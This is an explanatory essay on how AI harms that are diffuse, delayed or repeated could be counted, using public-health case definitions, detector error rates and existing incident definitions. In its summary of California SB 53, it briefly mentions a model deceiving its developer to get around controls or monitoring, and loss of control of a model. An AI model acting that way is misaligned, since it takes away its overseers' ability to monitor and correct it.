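# Case definitions for AI harms that are diffuse, delayed or spread across many users

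## What a case definition is, and which AI harms it has trouble with

A case definition is a written set of criteria for deciding whether a monitoring system counts an event. Public-health agencies have used case definitions for decades to count illnesses. People who track harm from artificial intelligence (AI) need them for the same reason, which is that two observers who count by different rules will get different totals from the same facts. The rule is easy to write for a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, because the crash involves one victim and one vehicle and happens at a specific time.

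Other harms are harder to count. If a chatbot slightly worsens a condition that many of its users already have, it is unclear how many incidents that is or when they happened.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental-health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had, in the raters' judgement, worsened a psychosis, a loss of contact with reality marked mainly by delusions or hallucinations. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. The popular name for this, "AI psychosis", is not a formal diagnosis, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026).

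Analysts could agree on the facts in these records and still count different numbers of incidents, because they apply different rules. They could report 28 incidents, or three, or a single incident under the name of the product. They could also count every conversation that fed a delusion, though nobody has that number. Dating the harm is also difficult. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 interactions after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the release date doesn't show when anyone got worse, and the study's design could not show that the model was the cause.

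### Surveillance and the parts of a case definition

In public health, surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data on health events in order to act on them. The definition used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also includes passing the results to people who can use them.

CDC's *Lesson 1*, the opening unit of an epidemiology course, describes how an epidemiologist counts cases, divides the count by the size of the population to get a rate, and compares that rate with the rate in another period or group. The epidemiologist must first decide what to call a case. This case definition starts with criteria for the condition: symptoms, signs that a doctor can observe, and laboratory results where a test exists. It may also limit cases by person, place and time.

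The case definitions for listeriosis, a bacterial infection that people can catch from food, show how limits on place and time work. The national surveillance definition requires a compatible illness and the presence of the bacterium in a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. Investigators of a 2000 outbreak in North Carolina kept both criteria, but also required patients to live in Winston-Salem and to have fallen ill between October 24, 2000 and January 4, 2001. They wanted to know what was making people ill in one city rather than how much listeriosis the country had. CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* explains that a time limit excludes similar illnesses unrelated to the outbreak.

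For a long time US states set their own rules for what counted as a case of a disease. Sacks (1985), in *Utilization of case definitions and laboratory reporting*, surveyed the chief epidemiologists of all 50 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, DC. All replied, and their answers varied substantially in how they defined reportable diseases and what they required before counting a case. A state that reported more hepatitis might have had more of the disease or a looser definition, and nobody could tell which from the national figures. In October 1990 CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists responded with *Case Definitions for Public Health Surveillance*, by Wharton, Chorba and colleagues, which CDC later described as the first uniform criteria for reporting cases.

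The entry for measles takes only a few lines. Its clinical part requires a generalised rash that lasts at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, a runny nose or inflamed eyes. The strength of the evidence then decides the grade:

- **Suspect:** any rash illness with fever.
- **Probable:** the illness meets the clinical part, but tests are missing or uninformative, and the patient has no known link to another probable or confirmed case.
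- **Confirmed:** a laboratory test shows measles, or the illness meets the clinical part and the patient has a link to a probable or confirmed case.

States were to send only the confirmed cases to the national system. The lower grades let officials start work before they are certain. They can class a patient as "suspected" while the laboratory runs its tests, then either change the grade to "confirmed" or remove the patient from the count. In a large outbreak, officials may leave some patients at a lower grade permanently, because testing everyone would be wasteful.

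AI records have only a partial equivalent. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for classifying the technical causes of failures, in which analysts mark each label as "known" or "potential". The marks show how certain the analyst is about the cause, but not whether the event should be counted at all.

### Why a surveillance definition is not a diagnosis

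"Surveillance demands uniformity, simplicity, and brevity," Wharton and colleagues wrote, and they warned doctors not to use these definitions to decide how to treat patients. Their example was a teenage boy with two swollen testicles, a known complication of mumps, at a school in the middle of a mumps outbreak. Any sensible doctor would diagnose mumps, but the surveillance definition excludes him unless a laboratory isolates the virus. Similarly, the Lyme disease definition requires a solitary rash to be at least five centimetres across, so a person with a four-centimetre rash and no later signs isn't counted, even though they may well have the disease and need treatment.

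The rule can also work the other way. A patient with a positive measles test counts even without the full set of symptoms.

Such mismatches are tolerable because the count is meant to track the disease, not to assess individual patients. If a rule leaves out the same kind of patient everywhere and every year, the figures can still show whether the disease is rising and where. They could not show this reliably if each state made its own exceptions, even sensible ones. Likewise, leaving a person out of a count of AI incidents does not mean the system did that person no harm, and a rule built for counting is a poor guide to who deserves compensation. Wharton and colleagues also warned against using their own list as the sole basis for reimbursement or for judging a patient's care.

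### Events, reports and records

An AI incident is, broadly, an event or series of events that implicates an AI system in harm, though definitions differ on whether near misses qualify. People usually count records, however, rather than events. The event is the harm itself, a report is someone's account of it, such as a news article or a lawsuit, and a record is a database entry based on one or more reports.

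The counts at each stage can differ widely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news coverage, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. The paper also gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for incidents with driverless vehicles. A chart that sorts such incidents by report date can easily put a harm in the wrong year.

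Many AI harms never reach an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. A case definition governs only that final judgement, and slow or diffuse harm tends to be lost at an earlier filter. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. Rewording the scope rule would not capture that event, although a published definition might help people know what to look for.

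One record can also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching records. They estimated that these records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the records concerned individual people. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two others, one summarising a company's statement about its users and the other an assessment of harmful chatbot personas.

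Conversely, several records can describe one event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools three incident databases, so it needed a written rule for merging records. The rule counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because wrongly merging records erases an incident, while failing to merge them leaves a duplicate.

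### Diffuse, delayed and repeated harm

**Diffuse harm** is a small rise in a common bad outcome across a population, where nobody can trace any single case to the AI system. An example is a chatbot slightly worsening users' existing conditions. The causal criterion, the part of a case definition that ties the event to the AI, is hard to apply to such harm.

Suppose 10,000 people with some condition use a chatbot, and 550 of them relapse in a month when 500 would have relapsed without it. The chatbot has caused 50 extra relapses, but no one can tell which ones. If the relapses otherwise look alike, each has a 1 in 11 chance of being one of the extra ones, so a case definition that requires the AI to be the probable cause of each case would give a count of zero. A definition that accepts any relapse after chatbot use would give a count of 550. Finding the true figure requires knowing how many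 relapses to expect without the chatbot, which is a fact about the population that isn't in any patient's file.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, where they applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents. For psychological harm from chatbots, they found that the usual causal test (would this harm have occurred but for the AI?) can't be answered for a single interaction. They call such harms standing conditions, meaning that they continue across a large population with no clear start, no end and no single event to isolate. So the date in the opening puzzle may be missing because there is none to find, rather than because of poor records.

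OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that Bergson and colleagues cite alongside their own. The figure does not show how many of those users the chatbot made worse, which a case definition for this harm would have to establish.

**Delayed harm** appears, or becomes recognisable, long after contact with the system, which makes it hard to set a time limit in the case definition. For an infection, knowledge of the disease can guide the limit, as in the 1990 Lyme definition, which allows no more than 30 days between exposure and the rash. Nobody knows the equivalent period for harm from a risk score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Severe financial burdens followed, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and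 colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. A limit of one year from the accusation could miss much of the damage, while a limit of twenty years would also include family troubles that had other causes.

**Repeated harm** occurs when the same failure harms many separate people, each of whom an investigator could in principle identify. For example, a machine-translation system can produce the same offensive translation for one user after another. Each instance may have a victim, a date and an obvious cause. The difficulty is in counting, because the case definition has to specify whether these instances are one case or several thousand.

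Public health sets the rules for counting cases disease by disease, and they differ. Under the 1990 list, a patient with genital herpes counts once, at the first diagnosis. A second attack of malaria in the same person counts again only if a different species of parasite caused it. For illness from food, the list also counts outbreaks, which normally require at least two people to fall ill in a similar way after eating the same food, though a single case of botulism is enough. These conventions work because everyone follows the same ones. People who monitor AI harms have yet to agree on any. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

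These kinds of harm overlap. The Dutch scandal was both delayed and repeated, since the same process harmed one family after another. A definition would need a workable time limit and a workable unit to count it.

### Where the comparison with disease is weak

A laboratory result can overrule the rest of the case definition for measles, but no laboratory test can establish that a chatbot's reply demeaned someone. This is the most obvious difference between counting diseases and counting AI harms, though counting diseases can also require judgment. Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness with fever and rash, has no distinctive test. Its definition requires fever, at least four of five physical findings, and the absence of a more reasonable explanation.

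Trained staff also disagree about diseases that do have tests. Krause, Brodhun and colleagues (2006), in *Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance*, sent written case examples to health departments across Germany and collected 7,870 classifications. Respondents named the right disease 89.0% of the time but chose the expected category of evidence only 51.8% of the time. The odds of a correct clinical classification were about three times as high when the clinical criteria came as a checklist instead of a narrative description. Better drafting could therefore reduce much of this disagreement.

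People disagree even about what counts as an AI harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 items. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. Agreement scores for "pity" and "erasure" were 0.09 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Each rater gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. Yet all four raters put the categories in almost the same order, and differed mainly on how severe the harms were in absolute terms. This is a problem for a case definition because counting requires a threshold, and people who rank harms the same way but set different thresholds will produce different totals. With only four raters, the exact scores deserve little weight, but it is plausible that differing thresholds cause the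 disagreement. A checklist can make raters apply a threshold consistently, but someone still has to decide where to set it, which is why Paeth and colleagues call the definition of an AI incident a matter of "semantics, values, and law".

The other weakness is that an AI system can change while its name stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT's default model gave a desirable reply about 40% of the time from January 2024 to July 2025, 80% in August and September 2025, and 92% in the last three months of that year. These estimates are rough because they were pieced together from OpenAI's partial disclosures. Even so, ChatGPT behaved very differently in June 2025 than in November 2025, and a record that names only "ChatGPT" does not distinguish the two exposures.

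Germs also vary, and public health handles this by writing the strain into the criteria. Under the 1990 entry for cholera, states count illness from toxin-producing *Vibrio cholerae* O1 and leave out other strains. An AI case definition could name the model version in the same way, but evidence of the version can be hard to get. A laboratory can identify the strain from a patient's sample, whereas a person who reports a chatbot's reply often cannot tell which version produced it. Paeth and colleagues warn that the technical details and logs that would settle such questions may be out of an editor's reach or permanently lost.

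## Sensitivity, specificity and the cost of a wide or narrow definition

A case definition's sensitivity is the share of true events that it counts, and its specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves out. Widening a definition usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and narrowing it does the reverse.

People who read a published count often want to know what share of the counted events are real. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on both the definition and how common the event is. For a rare harm, it can be very low even when sensitivity and specificity are both high.

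### Counting a rare harm among a million users

Suppose a company runs an automated detector over the conversations of one million users, and a harm affects 0.07% of the users. (OpenAI reported this percentage for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it is used here only as a realistic prevalence.) The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
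|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| **Not flagged** | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| **Total** | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 630 of the 700 affected users. It also wrongly flags 1% of the unaffected users, a group so large that this produces 9,993 false alarms. Only 5.9% of the flagged users are true cases. If the company published the share of users flagged as the rate of harm, it would report 1.06%, about 15 times the true figure.

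Epidemiologists call the flagged share the apparent prevalence. If *p* is the true prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then:

apparent prevalence = *Se*·*p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

The first term is the true cases the detector catches (0.063% of users in the example), and the second is the false alarms (0.999%). Dividing the first term by the sum of both gives the positive predictive value, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. The detector would flag about 1% of users even if the harm did not exist, so we cannot conclude from the number of flags alone that anyone has been harmed.

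Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to 999 and raises the predictive value to about 39%. But a stricter rule usually misses more true cases. If it caught only half of the affected users, 350 of its 1,349 flags (26%) would be true cases, and it would miss the other 350 affected users.

Editors who build a database from news coverage have an easier task, because journalists have already discarded most of the non-events. If half of 1,000 candidate reports describe true incidents, an editor with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity accepts 450 true incidents and five false ones. The predictive value is 99% instead of 5.9%. A definition that works well on news reports can therefore fail when a company applies it to its own logs. The editor's 90% sensitivity also covers only the reports that reached the database. Measuring the share of all true events that news coverage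 and editors together catch requires a fuller list for comparison, such as mandatory crash reports for driverless cars.

### Working back to the true figure

An analyst who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can run the calculation in reverse, using a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Multiplying out the brackets in the formula above and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

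apparent prevalence = *p*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* then gives the correction:

*p* = (apparent prevalence + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000623 / 0.89 = 0.0007. This matches the true figure of 700 users, but the formula cannot show which users they are.

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight error in the specificity has a large effect. Suppose the analyst assumes a specificity of 99%, but it is really 98.9%. The detector then flags 11,622 users, and the formula gives an estimate of 1,823 affected users, about 2.6 times the true number. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the estimate is minus 423 users, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less for a rare harm. If the analyst assumes a sensitivity of 90% but it is really 80%, the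 estimate is 621 instead of 700.

To estimate the detector's specificity, the company would have to test it on users it knows to be unaffected. Testing 9,900 of them would leave a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 0.1 percentage points. An error of that size multiplied the estimate by 2.6. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 990,000 unaffected users, nearly as many as the company has.

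Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which earlier researchers had estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

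Edwards and colleagues suggest that the largest barrier to using the correction may be the lack of good information about sensitivity and specificity. Estimates of both from a validation study must also apply to the people being counted. A company whose chatbot keeps changing cannot assume they do, since a new model may phrase its replies in ways that cause the detector to misclassify them.

### What the count is for

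The 10,623 flags may be good enough if the company wants early warning of an unfamiliar harm. Reviewers would have to read about 17 flagged cases to find each true one, which is tolerable if a missed pattern would go on hurting people and the company has enough reviewers. Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts to become harder as monitoring grows. Automated alerts also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

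The same detector would be close to useless for following a trend. If the number of affected users doubled from 700 to 1,400, the flags would rise by only 6%, from 10,623 to 11,246. With a specificity of 99.9%, the same doubling would raise them by 39%. If a software update lowered the specificity from 99% to 98.9% while the harm stayed the same, the flags would rise by 9%, more than when the harm doubled. A count meant to show trends therefore needs a narrow definition and a constant error rate.

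Researchers looking for a cause also need a narrow definition, because false cases shrink any measured difference between people who have the condition and people who don't. Lawmakers who require companies to report incidents need one too. A company that can be penalized for not reporting must be able to tell in advance which events it has to report, and a regulator with a small staff cannot investigate 17 reports to find one real case.

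### A definition for an illness of unknown cause

Public-health officials often need early warning and reliable figures from the same system. They needed both in the summer of 2019, when American doctors began seeing patients with severe lung damage who had used e-cigarettes. Twenty-five states had reported 215 possible cases to CDC by August 27. The condition later became known as EVALI, for "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury".

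Schier, Meiman and colleagues (2019), in *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*, published the first national definition, dated August 30. It had two grades:

- **Confirmed:** the patient had vaped, or inhaled superheated drug concentrates, in the 90 days before symptoms began. A chest scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs, initial tests found no infection, and the medical record contained no other plausible diagnosis.
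- **Probable:** the patient met the same criteria for vaping, the scan and other diagnoses. However, doctors had either found an infection or not done the minimum tests for one, and they believed that infection was not the sole cause of the illness.

The officials suspected a chemical but did not know which, and no single product had appeared in every case. They therefore kept the exposure criterion wide, covering any device and any substance, but asked for firmer evidence of the lung damage, which a scan could show.

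A narrower definition could have required fat-filled immune cells in lung fluid, which doctors in North Carolina had already used to help diagnose five patients with a form of pneumonia caused by inhaled fats. Among 53 patients in Illinois and Wisconsin, however, doctors had sampled the lung fluid of only 24, and only seven reports described finding such cells with the relevant stain. The requirement would have excluded most of the 53, many of them only because they hadn't been tested. Schier and colleagues also noted that nobody yet knew whether the cells were part of the disease or only a sign of vaping.

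On September 18 CDC issued a revised version, *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019). It spelled out the minimum tests for infection more clearly and otherwise changed little. CDC noted that it would update the criteria as information came in.

Reported EVALI cases had reached 2,172 by November 13. *Characteristics of Hospitalized and Nonhospitalized Patients in a Nationwide Outbreak* (Chatham-Stephens, Roguski and colleagues, 2019) reports case status for 2,006 patients, of whom 52% were confirmed and 48% probable. Among the 110 patients who had not been hospitalized, only 12% were confirmed. Influenza season was approaching and would bring many people who vaped and had a fever and cough for ordinary reasons, and no specific test could distinguish them from EVALI patients. CDC decided to stop collecting data on nonhospitalized patients because reporting them would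 burden health departments and seemed unlikely to add much to the investigation.

CDC narrowed the definition in the middle of the outbreak. It also applied the new rule to its earlier counts, removing 175 nonhospitalised cases, which left 2,291 cases on December 4 (CDC, 2019). If it had kept those 175 cases and only stopped adding new nonhospitalised ones, the total would have mixed two definitions.

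Ghinai, Navon and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of Persons Who Report Using Only Nicotine-Containing Products*, called the wide definition used in Illinois "intentionally sensitive" and acknowledged that some people it counted might not have had EVALI. Of 121 patients they interviewed, 104 had vaped products containing THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, and 44% of those were confirmed cases. Nine patients showed no sign of THC use, and none of them was a confirmed case. Most of the nine had not had the required tests for infection. They may have had some other illness, or nicotine products may have injured them by another route. The investigators could consider these possibilities only because the wide definition included these patients.

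By then laboratory researchers strongly suspected vitamin E acetate, an additive in some THC products. CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury* (2020) reports that researchers found it in the lung fluid of 48 of 51 EVALI patients and in none of the fluid from a healthy comparison group. If half of those 51 patients had been misclassified influenza cases, the link would have looked much weaker. CDC stopped collecting case reports in February 2020, saying that the main cause had been identified and cases had fallen steeply. The final count was 2,807 hospitalised cases or deaths, including 68 confirmed deaths.

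People who count AI harms could borrow the wide exposure criterion and the two grades, but they should be careful with the rule that excluded other plausible diagnoses. That rule suited EVALI because the typical patient was 24 years old, an age at which lungs seldom fail without a clear reason. In the Tennessee study of chatbots and psychosis, most patients already had symptoms. An existing illness is always a plausible alternative explanation, so the rule could exclude most of the cases. The wording for probable EVALI cases would work better, because it would let a clinician record that, in their judgement, the existing illness was not the sole cause of the deterioration.

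### When annotators disagree

All these calculations assume that someone can tell a true case from a false one. Most AI harms have no laboratory test to confirm them, so if reviewers disagree about the reports, nobody can determine the definition's sensitivity or specificity.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, faced this problem when it classified entries in the AI Incident Database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the framework CSET developed from about 100 incidents and a year of annotation. The framework requires an AI system, an identifiable person or thing that was harmed or at risk of harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. It also separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which an outsider usually cannot observe.

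Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. The annotators could answer "maybe" to many of the questions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, including whether the incident involved AI and whether the technology was clearly linked to the outcome. Some instructions favour specificity. For example, annotators could record discrimination only on clear evidence, not because they expected it from such a system.

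Annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish football club that installed an automated camera to follow the ball. During a match in October 2020, the camera kept tracking an official's bald head instead, and viewers missed the play. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the official suffered emotional distress, and therefore harm.

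CSET dealt with the problem partly by narrowing what it recorded. For the AI Incident Database, it tracked three types of intangible harm: detrimental content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It chose these because they were common and of wide interest, and because annotators could assess them with reasonable certainty. It left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions. It also stopped trying to separate actual from potential intangible harm, because the line was unclear and news reports often lacked the necessary detail.

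These choices probably made the data more consistent, but they reduced sensitivity, especially to diffuse and delayed harm. If a chatbot deepened someone's delusions without causing physical injury or financial loss, the case would qualify only if it fitted one of the three types, for instance because the chatbot had promoted self-harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET paper, has a similar boundary. It still requires a direct link and leaves out harms that rarely appear as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

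Paeth and colleagues report that CSET reduced the variation between annotators by refining its definitions, examples and questions, but could not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Annotators' training also matters. In a trial for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of its authors labelled five incidents. They disagreed most about the type of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third.

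Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a larger scale in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children and compared two coders' labels on a random sample of 150, before the coders discussed their differences. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the coders scored 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system had failed. By a common convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. In 8.4% of all the incidents, the reports did not contain enough information to assign any category of harm to the individual child.

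A language model can apply one set of instructions to a whole database, which is a reason to consider using one in place of human annotators. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, a model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators more closely than the annotators matched each other, but the model chose exactly the same set of labels as a given annotator for only about half of the records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database, and reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other.

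Such consistency would help track trends, but MIT warns that its scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events. The count would omit these harms even if a model applied the scale perfectly.

### Grades of certainty

Editors can also record how sure they are, as CDC did with confirmed and probable cases. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the most developed version for AI incidents, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which uses the labels "known" and "potential". It is designed for cases where outsiders seldom know the technical cause. Annotators first label what the system was for, which news reports usually make clear. They then use their own expertise and earlier incidents involving similar systems to infer how the system worked and why it failed.

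"Known" means that the annotator is nearly certain, and "potential" means that the annotator has above-average certainty. Annotators attach the relevant passages from the reports and explain their reasoning, so that later editors can raise or lower the grade. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% were potential. Accepting only known labels would therefore have discarded just over half of them, while accepting all of them would have mixed documented facts with educated guesses.

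The grades also have weaknesses. Because annotators consult the labels on earlier incidents, a mistaken guess about one translation system can make the same guess look more plausible for the next. Two incidents with the same "potential" cause are then not independent evidence for it. People may also disagree about the grade. Coders working with Jiao and colleagues could mark an incident as a plausible worst case when reports could not confirm that harm had occurred. Their agreement on these marks was 0.58, lower than for the type of harm or failure, although it was measured with a slightly different statistic.

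One objection to grading cases is that it only postpones the decision about what to count, and EVALI gives this some support. In November 2019 almost half of the cases were still only probable, and CDC included them in its published total. A single wide definition would have produced the same number.

But postponing the decision has advantages when evidence is still arriving or users need different thresholds. The grades let Ghinai and colleagues see that all nine patients with no sign of THC use were in the weaker group, which a single yes-or-no count would have hidden. Researchers could study the confirmed cases while health departments followed up the probable ones. In an AI database, a regulator could look into every possible link between a product and self-harm, while a statistician charted only the documented cases. The objection does show that anyone who publishes a total has to state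 which grades it includes and keep to that choice from year to year.

A higher grade also reflects how thoroughly someone investigated the case. Patients who were not hospitalised resembled hospital patients in age, sex and use of THC products, yet far fewer of them were classed as confirmed cases, perhaps because they had fewer tests. AI incidents will tend to be best documented when there is a lawsuit, a police report or a company disclosure. Counting only confirmed incidents would therefore overrepresent car crashes relative to unfair credit scores, even if the credit scores hurt more people. Readers could at least see this bias if each grade were tied to listed evidence, such as a conversation log or a clinician's written assessment, rather than to an annotator's overall confidence.

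This approach suits delayed and repeated harm, because a log or medical record may still turn up and settle an individual case. It helps much less with diffuse harm. In the earlier relapse example, each case had only a 1 in 11 chance of being due to the chatbot. That is too low even to count as "potential", and if the relapses look alike, no later evidence about a single patient will raise it.

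## How databases and laws now define an AI incident

Grading the evidence for a case helps only if a definition covers the case. Two public databases, one intergovernmental organisation and three legislatures have defined "AI incident" or a narrower term. A harm can meet one of these definitions but not the others.

### Six definitions

The AI Incident Database covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a causal part. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The threshold for harm is low, so a court filing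 that lawyers later corrected or an unjustified account suspension may qualify, but a chatbot outage that merely annoys thousands of users does not.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is another public collection. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm.

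The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its definition of an AI incident in 2024 and later reused it in a reporting framework meant as a global benchmark. The definition covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may affect the health of one person or of "groups of people", critical infrastructure, human rights and some other legal rights, or "property, communities or the environment". If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event a hazard instead.

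The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", in Article 3(49). This is an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report these incidents.

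California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
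- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident", as the newsletter *AISN #63* summarises it. The statute also restricts how the harm may come about. The causes listed in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) include a model evading its developer's control, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

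New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, effective January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

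| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Severity threshold | Can a series count? | Who must report, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Incident Database** | No, near harm counts | More than ordinary inconvenience | Yes, if it is traceable | Nobody; anyone may submit a report |
| **AIAAIC** | No, potential harm counts | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Not mentioned; the event must be "sudden" | Nobody; anyone may submit a report |
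| **OECD (2024)** | Yes | None, though a separate "serious" tier exists | Yes, explicitly | Nobody |
| **EU, Article 3(49)** | Yes, or a breach of rights law | Death, or serious harm or disruption; none stated for rights | Not mentioned | Providers of high-risk systems: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| **California, SB 53** | Yes, except for deception by a model | One death or bodily injury for theft or loss of control; otherwise the catastrophic-risk thresholds | Not mentioned; catastrophic risk requires a "single incident" | Frontier developers: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
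| **New York, RAISE Act** | As in California | As in California | As in California | Frontier developers: 72 hours, from 2027 |

### The words that decide whether diffuse harm counts

The OECD's wording most easily covers harm without a date or a known victim. It includes a "circumstance", which need not have a clear start, and harm to "groups of people" or "communities", whose members need not be identified. An analyst who could demonstrate the 50 extra relapses in the earlier chatbot example could count them as harm to the health of a group. The EU text is similar but lacks "circumstance", "series of events", "groups of people" and "communities". Its health criterion refers to "a person", so a provider could argue that extra relapses do not meet it if no individual patient can be identified as harmed.

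Both texts include the words "directly or indirectly", so they cover harm that results from someone else's decision, such as a doctor's decision to trust a faulty scan analysis. This wording helps little with diffuse harm, where no one knows which patients the system affected.

The word "sudden" in AIAAIC's definition seems to exclude slow harms, but an editor might accept one that becomes public suddenly through a leak or a lawsuit. The number of incidents recorded would then depend more on publicity than on harm.

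The AI Incident Database accepts ongoing episodes and normally dates them from the earliest documented harm. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits this rule reasonably well, since investigators could identify families and decisions. The 50 extra relapses do not fit, because Atherton and McGregor exclude "aggregate claims that cannot be resolved into identifiable events" unless the claims describe a bounded episode. If a study reports only a pattern, editors are to file it as an "issue", a category for harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". A population study that measured real harm would therefore be filed with warnings about harm that might never happen.

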